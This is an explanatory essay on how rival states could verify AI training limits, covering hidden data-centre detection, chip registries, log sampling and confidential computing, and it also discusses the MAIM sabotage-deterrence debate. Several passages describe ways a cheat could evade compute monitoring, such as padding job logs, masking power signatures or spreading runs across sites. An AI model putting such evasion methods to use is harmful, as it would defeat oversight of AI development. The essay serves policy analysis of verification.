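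The sources may also fail together. A country that makes its own chips, pays for them through a state bank and watches its engineers closely weakens three of the five at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the project's secrecy is good enough to defeat every source, and that otherwise each has an independent 40 per cent chance of detecting the project. Each source still has an average chance of 20 per cent, but their combined chance is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46 per cent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would be 20 per cent, the same as for a single source.

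Time matters as much as the number of sources. With five independent sources, the chance of detection is 24 per cent in 90 days, 67 per cent in one year and 89 per cent in two years, which is about as long as it takes to build a large data centre. A secret training run inside an existing data centre may therefore be over before anyone has had much chance to notice it. An undeclared site is exposed during construction as well as during training.

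*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* draws a hopeful conclusion from similar reasoning. A state that openly breaks an agreement can try as often as it likes, but one that wants to cheat in secret "is caught if they fail to stay hidden even once". Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 67 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be at least 1.5 times the gain, and with 46 per cent at least 2.2 times. This argument supports using many imperfect checks, but it assumes that observers will recognise the cheat's mistake, which in practice appears among many oddities that have innocent explanations.

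### Why a first alarm is not enough

Suppose a country has 10,000 large buildings and five of them are hidden data centres. A computer program screens satellite pictures of all 10,000, catching 90 per cent of the hidden sites and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the other buildings. On average, it finds 4.5 of the five hidden sites but also flags about 200 other buildings. About one flag in 45 is correct, compared with one in six in the earlier example of a nationwide search, because the hidden sites are rarer and the program makes more mistakes.

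A government that accused its rival after every alarm would be wrong almost every time, and its later accusations would have little credibility. It also could not easily ask to inspect 200 buildings, since many might belong to the army or to companies with secrets to protect. It needs a second source to shorten the list of suspect buildings.

If an independent second source has the same error rates, it confirms about four of the hidden sites and wrongly confirms about four of the 200 innocent buildings. An alarm that passes both tests is about as likely to be right as wrong. A third source of the same quality would leave between three and four hidden sites and most likely no innocent ones. Each test also misses a tenth of the real sites, so requiring more sources to agree means missing more violations.

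A second source of evidence helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts. Like data centres, they have large cooling systems and draw steady power day and night. If a program mistook a mine's cooling equipment for a data centre's, data from the electricity company would not reveal the mistake. Evidence about chip purchases or a conversation with a former employee would be more likely to show what the site was.

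If ten teams of analysts each need two weeks to investigate a building, they will take about 41 weeks to check the roughly 204 buildings that the program flagged. A 90-day training run that began on the day of the first alarm would end more than six months before they finished.

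## What could be verified if rivals agreed to be monitored?

Analysts working from outside might need most of a year to check 204 suspect buildings. If the two governments had agreed to monitor each other, officials could ask the owners what was inside, compare the answers with chip records and electricity readings, and send inspectors to any building where these didn't match.

Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and to let each one be monitored. Both countries could keep building more powerful models, and each would get warning of what the other was about to attempt. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency response to a surprise would do more harm than secrecy does good.

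Daley does not specify a threshold. The examples below assume 10²⁶ FLOP, which about 32,000 H100-equivalents could perform in 90 days, or a site the size of Colossus in about two weeks.

### Declaring sites and chips

Under Daley's agreement, national law would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips. Other countries would have to take part too, because a company could otherwise rent chips abroad.

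Verification would start with a registry of who owns which AI chips and where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart suggest also registering any data centre that uses more than one megawatt, even if it has no AI chips yet, because its owner could install some later. One megawatt can power roughly 1,000 H100s, and the world has thousands or tens of thousands of data centres of that size.

Baker and colleagues think a list of sites is less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, because the record would contain a company's models and methods. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. A complete Chinese list would probably include several hundred thousand smuggled chips, showing Washington where American export rules had failed and which companies to punish. Negotiators might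 have to offer an amnesty to get an honest list.

### Counting chips and checking where they are

Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips at a large site instead of counting them all. If the owner had removed 5 per cent of the chips on the site's inventory, checking 60 entries at random would reveal at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. Inspectors would need more than serial numbers to identify each chip, because smugglers have already copied serial numbers onto other machines.

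A chip can identify itself more reliably with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The inspector sends the chip a random message, and the chip uses the key to produce a signature that anyone can check but nobody without the key can forge. The chip can also sign statements about what it has run, which is called attestation.

The owner might still move the chips after the inspectors left. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose cameras pointed at the chips and jointly monitored gates, which have a precedent in missile treaties. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory onward.

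Signal timing could show roughly where a chip is without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A radio link is faster, so a cautious limit would be 1,500 kilometres. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer, so several servers together can establish the region.

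The method fails if someone extracts the private key, since a cheap computer near the server could then answer for a chip on another continent. Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute because its signals are easy to fake and the chips would need antennas. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. The software could help an honest owner keep track of chips, but a government that wanted to hide chips would not install it.

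### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues say monitors must check four things: that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known sites did no other large-scale work, and that no large hidden clusters exist. A sensible cheat would choose the kind of violation that monitors were least likely to catch. If they had a 95 per cent chance of catching each of three kinds and a 20 per cent chance of catching the fourth, the cheat would choose the fourth and face about a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

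Monitors can check for extra work at a known site by adding up chip-hours. A site with 200,000 chips has 432 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its log covers 400 million, the other 32 million would be enough to train DeepSeek's V3 about 11 times.

The owner might say that those chips were idle, and a power meter could test that claim. A dishonest owner could instead exaggerate how long the permitted work took. If a job needed 80 hours and the owner logged 100, a fifth of the site's capacity would be free for something else. Over 90 days at a site like Colossus, that fifth would provide 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the threshold. Monitors therefore need to know how fast each job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

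An owner might also make training look like serving customers in the power readings by running it 20 per cent slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording how much power the approved work uses. After that, the inspector would need only the power readings, and would ask questions if the pattern changed.

Another option is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips. Monitors could compare this traffic with the declared work in much more detail than power readings allow, but the traffic would also contain the company's secrets.

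### Rerunning random samples

Monitors can test whether a training log is true by repeating part of the training. Developers already save snapshots of a model during training, and the log would divide the run into segments between snapshots. The developer first gives the secretariat a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole log, so that any later change to it can be detected. The secretariat then picks segments at random. Computers that both sides trust rerun each one from its opening snapshot, using the declared code and data, and check whether they arrive at the closing snapshot.

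If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the chance that a random one is true is 0.99, and the chance that 300 are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Rerunning 300 segments therefore finds at least one false segment with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

The length of the log hardly affects the result. If Colossus divided 90 days of work into 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them, or 0.3 per cent, would take about 600 trusted chips another 90 days. Shorter segments would need fewer chips, but the developer would have to store more snapshots.

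A cheat who falsified only 0.1 per cent of the log's segments would have a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection in a sample of 300. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 16 per cent of what Colossus can do in 90 days. Hiding it there would mean falsifying about that share of the log, and a sample of 20 segments would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing this. If the cheat spread the run over 16 such sites, the false share would fall to 1 per cent at each, and inspectors would again need 300 samples across all the sites.

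These figures hold only if a rerun always detects a false segment. If it detects only half of them, the chance of catching the cheat who falsified 1 per cent falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Honest work can also fail the test, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so two runs of the same code can differ slightly. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to match, a sample of 300 would produce at least one false alarm for 26 per cent of honest logs. Monitors could accept small differences, but a cheat might learn to stay within the tolerance. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem.

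Sampling cannot catch work that is missing from the log. If a government keeps 50,000 chips in a building it never declared, the secretariat will not find them by rerunning 300 logged segments, or even every logged segment. It would need chip counts, informants and other outside sources that a rival can use without an agreement. Inspections at chip factories would make the counts more accurate for new chips, but would not find chips that are already missing.

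Licensing could reduce the problem of undeclared chips by making them stop working once their licences expire. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that regularly need a new signed licence, which an official could deliver on a physical drive if the chips were offline. But China would have to build the same lock into its own chips, and software locks added to existing chips would probably not stop a determined state.

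### Suspect sites and people who talk

When the evidence is inconsistent, Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site. If doubts remain, they could demand closer monitoring there, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a limited penalty. The host government should be able to spot a violation by one of its own companies before foreigners do. If it reported the company promptly, it would look less complicit.

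All this would have to happen quickly, because a site like Colossus could reach the threshold in two weeks. Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it finds a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied. He wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

Governments have been reluctant to demand inspections of each other's suspect sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand one at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. An inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser. An AI agreement might therefore work better if inspections were routine and didn't require an accusation.

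Interviews with staff could provide information that meters cannot. Wasil and colleagues recommend holding them regularly and in person, because a government could block its employees from contacting a foreign monitor. If everyone at a site had a private interview, a worker who reported a violation would also be harder to identify.

Money may encourage people to speak. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three informants shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. An AI engineer in China or at a secret American site would face far greater risks, including prison, and might have to leave the country with their family to collect a reward.

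Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, and their caution is supported by the fact that Biopreparat stayed secret for so long.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, would cover all four parts of the monitors' task, so if one failed, the others could still work. Their July 2025 assessment drew on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. It is the main source for the last two columns of the table.

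| Layer | Use in Daley's agreement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they ran | Early versions in commercial chips; a pilot with safety tests | Protection against a state that has the chips in its hands |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with the log | Mostly designs | Suitable devices, and proof that a cluster did only the declared work |
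| Power and other sensors | Readings test whether the log is complete; trusted computers rerun samples | Ordinary meters | Tests that a cheat cannot fool, and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report undeclared runs or sites | Programmes in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare staff accounts with the log | Long use in other inspections | A reliable way to recognise lies |
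| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden sites and false declarations | In use now | Evidence that a third party can check |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is more convincing for declared sites than for hidden ones. Taps and meters only work on chips they are attached to, so against a hidden site both depend on the same chip count. A mistake in that count would weaken several layers at once.

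The UK AI Security Institute has tested part of the first layer in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The pilot ran safety tests using confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties combine encrypted data inside a program both have approved. This lets a tester examine a model without seeing the model itself, while preventing the developer from seeing the test questions. However, all the participants wanted the pilot to succeed.

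In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, a successful attack on similar technology. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They could use the keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on those processors. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against attackers who can open the machine. In Daley's agreement, the country under inspection would own the machine and could open it whenever inspectors were away.

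### Feasibility ratings

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of methods. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needed some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. "Low" means the method was politically intractable or technically very difficult. The times cover designing and introducing each method.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
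|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting and identifying chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates and perimeters | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by signal timing | High | 2–4 years |
| Licences for existing chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Confidential computing secure enough for the purpose | Medium | 1–4 years |
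| Chips that destroy themselves if someone tampers with them | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A separate secure processor beside each AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

The ratings assume a worldwide political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even with that assumption, Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings and call them quick estimates. Governments have made no such effort in the two years since they published the report, so a method rated at two to four years is not necessarily close to ready.

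The monitoring methods that could start soonest require the most access. Within months, governments could send inspectors to count chips, but the devices that might replace those visits need years of development. A country that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to admit many inspectors. If it waited for better devices, its rival could train undeclared models in the meantime.

### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

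Access that shows a country is keeping an agreement can also expose its secrets, a problem Coe and Vaynman identified in earlier arms control. Daley argues that AI could make this worse, because software used to detect banned training runs can also find other patterns in the same data. A series of innocent reports may reveal how often a company starts experiments, and records of broken chips may show how reliable a country's computers are. The monitored country also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data in five years, with better software.

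He describes a feedback loop. A government that fears such discoveries provides less data, so the other side is less sure that it is complying. The other side then develops better analysis or asks for more access, which makes the first government more afraid. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which would expose still more.

Suppose a deal requires a 44 per cent chance of detecting violations, and the data China provides give American analysts only a 40 per cent chance. Better software would raise this to 50 per cent, enough for a deal, but it could also reveal Chinese companies' research schedules. If China responded by withholding data until the chance fell to 35 per cent, the better software would have made a deal less likely.

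The loop is a serious risk, but Daley doesn't measure how strong it is. It does the most damage if hosts react to better software by withholding more information than the software has gained. They might not, especially if rivals could learn much of it anyway from satellites, job advertisements and spies. The size of the problem also depends on how much the monitoring equipment reveals, which engineers can test.

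### Revealing only the answer

Daley wants monitoring to have what he calls filterability. The system should separate the answer to whether the host is complying from everything else a monitor might learn, and the host should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. The host would then not have to rely on an inspector's promise to ignore the rest of the data.

In the sampling example, the trusted computers could handle the secret code and data and report only whether each segment matched. The answers for 300 segments contain 300 bits of information. A model with 100 billion numbers, each stored in two bytes, contains 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it through these answers. The answers could still leak simpler secrets, since one bit is enough to reveal whether a project exists. Under Daley's agreement, rivals deliberately disclose some of these secrets, because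 declaring a run reveals when it will start and that it will be large.

Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, according to Daley. He says that some leakage is unavoidable and that these results do not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

China and the United States would each suspect a trusted computer built by the other of hiding a back door. Scher and Thiergart think a simple processor beside each AI chip would be easier for both sides to examine than the AI chip, because it could be much slower. One version would sit with the AI chip in a sealed box that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimate that a basic version that only checks location would take one to two years, and mass production and installation another year.

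A monitoring device that can destroy a chip could become a weapon if the rival learned how to trigger it, so a device that only reports would be less threatening. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with devices that can punish as well as monitor, for example by requiring several parties to approve any punitive action.

Monitors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping them into pods of about 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow one to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code. At the rate assumed earlier for the 300-megawatt site, one pod would produce about 256,000 tokens of text a second, or roughly 8 megabits, so limiting the outside connection to 100 megabits a second would leave plenty of room. But at that limit, sending a full set of adjustments for the hypothetical 100-billion-number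 model would take almost four and a half hours, so the pods could not exchange them after every step of a training run.

The limit would be less effective against training methods such as DiLoCo. If pods exchanged results only once every 500 ten-second steps and compressed them by a factor of 100, they would again lose only 3 per cent of their time. This training might work poorly across 1,600 separate pods, but negotiators who relied on slow connections would still need to review the limit often. Owners would also object if the limit prevented them from serving images or video, which need much more bandwidth than text.

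### Testing before a treaty

Nuclear negotiators could settle some technical arguments before they agreed on a treaty. From 1976, a Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva to work out how countries could share data from earthquake sensors. It organised international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, which showed what the sensors could detect and where the exchange of data failed. Its work later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996.

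Daley sees this as evidence that scientists from rival countries can test a monitoring system before their governments agree on limits. He notes that the work took two decades and happened within existing arms control institutions. AI chips and training methods change too fast for such a long process, so he proposes short trials that participants can revise and repeat, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises.

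Two rival governments could test monitoring on a small cluster, using a model of no commercial value, so that neither had to open a sensitive site. One team would try to hide a training run, and another would look for it using power readings, network data and samples from the log. They would record how often the searchers found the run, how quickly, and what else they learned.

Daley wants such trials to have agreed rules, disclosed funding and independent replication. If publishing the details would help a cheat, a panel trusted by both sides could keep the methods secret and publish only the conclusions and their margins of error. Critics could still argue that a 5 per cent chance of missing a violation was too high, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time an agreement was close.

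### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are talking about AI, though not about anything as demanding as Daley's agreement. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. In September 2026 the two countries held an AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, the first under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two presidents then agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

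ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of talks on AI, but the quoted passages mention no declarations of training runs, chip counts or inspections. The governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November. The announcements are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one calls them the "AI Dialogue".

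On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help monitors, who need to agree on what a test result means. The incident channel is less useful for verification, because each government decides what to report and can only report what it knows.

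The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

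TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also still have to decide what counts as a major operation. The promise to keep humans in charge would be much harder to verify than a declaration of training runs. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks, while an army could remove a human decision from its software in minutes without any outsider seeing the difference.

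The dispute over chips also makes cooperation harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that Bessent defended the restrictions and said American companies needed to keep their lead. A Chinese official might reasonably conclude that a full list of China's chips would help Washington decide what to restrict next.

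Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Daley's agreement would not cap what either country could build, but it would need national laws and a joint secretariat with access to American companies' records, which Trump might well consider such regulation. He and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

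## What happens when rivals misjudge each other's progress?

Without an agreement like the one Daley proposes, the United States and China have to judge each other's AI work from satellite pictures, chip counts and whatever their spies find. Either government can miss a real advance or mistake ordinary commercial activity for an attempt to gain a decisive lead.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist writing in AI Frontiers, describes how American analysts might overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might fail to notice that a Chinese developer has adopted a powerful new model design.

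As in the search for hidden data centres, analysts who act on weaker evidence miss fewer real projects but raise more false alarms. The harm from these errors depends on how their government responds. A government that overestimates its rival may only spend more on its own AI, but under one prominent proposal it would attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, could dominate all others. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to achieving superintelligence, and if every government expected such sabotage, none would dare to try.

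The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating reply. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The saboteur would start with small, covert operations, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps is meant to give the other side chances to back down.

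Hendrycks's main example of a red line, an activity that would trigger sabotage, is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. To enforce this red line, a government needs to know several things about its rival. The last column of the table is inferred from the earlier sections' evidence on satellites, chips and spying.

| Step | What the watching state must know | How well it can know this from outside |
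|---|---|---|
| Notice a project | Where the large clusters are and who uses them | Large sites well, their users poorly |
| Decide that it crosses the red line | Whether AI systems are doing research on their own | Poorly, without an insider, stolen files or the company's own statements |
| Choose a target | Which sites the project uses and where it keeps copies of its models | Some sites, but few of the copies |
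| Decide whether to escalate | How much the sabotage set the project back | Damaged buildings well, lost research poorly |

### Arnold's four objections

Arnold thinks MAIM could work, but only if states can observe each other much better than the proposal assumes. He first objects that compute, chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that new algorithms, model designs and ways to learn from less data may matter as much. A foreign government can't photograph these, but he wants agencies to track them too, along with talent and energy.

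He also fears that AI may advance faster than agencies can observe it. In the fastest scenario described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system would become superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. An agency that needs weeks to confirm a report would be too late.

Third, development is spread over many companies. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. The MAIM paper predicts that AI-assisted verification will help in the far future, when development may be less centralised. Arnold replies that these tools may arrive only after a rival has passed the critical point. The number of companies matters less for monitoring the largest training runs, which still need sites that satellites can find, than for monitoring research ideas, which can come from any of the companies.

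Finally, spying can cause a crisis. The victim of a break-in can't tell whether the intruder came to check its progress or to steal its methods. It may respond with more secrecy or with false information that understates its progress, leaving the spy's government less certain than before.

### Would the threat work?

Other critics question whether sabotage could deter anyone. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a rival must be unable to reach the goal without crossing it, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is. The state making the threat must also have the means and the will to carry it out. The threatened cost must exceed what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must take costs into account.

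Automated research is a poor red line by these standards. Developers hand over research to AI a little at a time, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. By the time AI systems do all of it, there may be little time left to react. MIRI also finds MAIM's argument circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

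Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier snapshot if someone tampers with the model. A developer that saves a snapshot every day and discovers the tampering after ten days loses about 11 days' work. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. The players' choices are weak evidence of what real attacks would achieve, but they show that informed people may choose to race even when they expect sabotage.

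MIRI would move the red line back to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor much better than research. But this would turn MAIM into a plan to prevent advanced AI altogether, and some of AI's benefits would be lost. MIRI supports stopping frontier development, so it accepts that loss more readily than most governments would.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to strike back. None of this is certain with AI sabotage. Fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur, since the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. MAIM would also require governments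 to change their current views that training a model is normal business and that a missile strike on a data centre is an outrage.

Three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion, which one of them summarises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr). They doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. They also think a state that reached superintelligence quickly could use it to block an attack meant to stop its progress, which would give states a reason to move fast. They describe a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia because nobody could be sure when the dangerous moment had come.

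### The authors' replies

Hendrycks and Khoja answer these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments fearing for their survival will consider sabotage with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least add agreed warnings, limited first steps and, eventually, verification.

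This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the danger of the race. It doesn't answer Arnold's narrower point, because a government committed to sabotage has more reason to act on a false alarm than one that isn't. The reply also assumes that governments already think this way, but Mazarr sees little sign of it and reports that Chinese experts mostly regard the competition as gradual.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If they are right, Arnold's scenario of a breakthrough within days matters less. But a government would still have to notice when the recursion starts. A foreign agency would have had trouble checking OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research "intern" or working out when that happened.

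They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure must be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. States could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Americans would know at once if their grid failed, whereas a recursion would happen inside someone else's building. A vague red line may well make a rival cautious, but it doesn't help an analyst decide whether the rival has crossed it.

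The reply to Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with nuclear weapons is stronger. MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, so a state needs neither weapons that survive a first strike nor proof of who attacked it. The risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if the saboteur stays anonymous. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. An anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim may take it for an accident or blame another country.

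MAIM's proponents reply to MIRI that sabotage can be useful without ending a project. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of chips in large, hot buildings, and on supply chains that powerful states could block for months or years. Protecting all this would take a developer time and money, and a rival that did so while refusing to talk would reveal its intentions. MAIM also only has to hold for some years, until states can verify an agreement. Delay is therefore more valuable than MIRI allows, if governments use the time to negotiate.

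Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push rivals to negotiate. Monitoring would begin with spying and develop into inspections, because states rarely accept inspections without a strong reason. This partly resolves the circularity MIRI found, but only if the early spying is accurate enough to prevent a mistaken attack.

The RAND researchers had called threats of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that seeking total dominance is what is coercive, and that stopping it is self-defence. They also expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But by their reasoning, sabotage is self-defence only if the target really was seeking dominance, so the argument again depends on good intelligence.

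Delaney later tried to quantify the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate raises the combined chance to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15 per cent.

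### How much suspicion is enough?

A simple calculation shows why fear of superintelligence could make governments act on weak evidence. Suppose sabotage costs a government C, whether or not its suspicion is right. Doing nothing costs L if the suspicion is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the suspicion has probability p, the expected cost of doing nothing is p × L, so sabotage looks worthwhile when

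p > C/L.

With C = 10 and L = 100, a 10 per cent suspicion that a project is a bid for dominance is enough for the government to attack. If its estimates were accurate, nine out of ten attacks at exactly this threshold would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance. If the government feared a loss of 1,000, a 1 per cent suspicion would be enough.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that sabotage fails or the victim retaliates. If sabotage works with probability s and retaliation adds an expected harm R, the threshold becomes (C + R)/(s × L). All the figures below are invented.

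| Case | C | L | s | R | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage always works, no retaliation | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Sabotage works half the time | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| The victim may also retaliate | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 80% |
| Same risks, ten times the feared loss | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 30 | 8% |

The risk of retaliation can strongly restrain a government, unless it fears a large enough loss from holding back. It therefore matters whether superintelligence would bring total dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance makes a country helpless. Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. If dozens survived, the leading state would still have to fear retaliation.

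Waiting for better evidence can also greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent suspicion, C = 10, L = 100, and sabotage always works. Attacking now means a loss of 10, and never attacking means an expected loss of 20. If the government could learn the truth by waiting a month, it would attack only if the suspicion was right, and its expected loss would be 2. Now suppose that, if the suspicion is right, there is a 5 per cent chance that the project can no longer be sabotaged after that month. The expected loss from waiting rises to 0.2 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100) = 2.9, still far below 10. Waiting is better than attacking now unless that chance exceeds 44 per cent.

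The dispute about speed therefore matters. A government can usually take another month to investigate if a recursion takes a year, but the same delay may be disastrous if it takes a week.

Arnold describes how mutual fear could remove even this chance to wait. Each government may decide to strike first because it thinks its rival suspects a breakthrough and is about to attack. Suppose a government has only a 5 per cent suspicion, so that it expects to lose 5 by waiting, half of the 10 it would lose by carrying out sabotage. If it also sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival will strike first and do damage of 50, and believes its own attack would prevent this, it expects to lose another 10 by waiting. The total of 15 exceeds the loss from sabotage, although the evidence about the rival's AI hasn't changed.

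### When uncertainty restrains

Some uncertainty may make states more careful. In 1949, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust in paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe it. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. The essay also says AI could make nuclear forces harder to track by helping armies with decoys and false signals. That could lead to arms racing and more aggressive spying, but it could also discourage a first strike, because the attacker couldn't be confident of finding every weapon.

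For AI projects, this suggests the effect depends on what a government is unsure about. If it doubts that sabotage would work, perhaps because the rival may have copied its model to another site, s is lower and the threshold for attacking rises. Doubt about how far the rival has advanced is more dangerous because, when the threshold is low, it can leave a government suspicious enough to attack when better evidence would have dispelled the suspicion.

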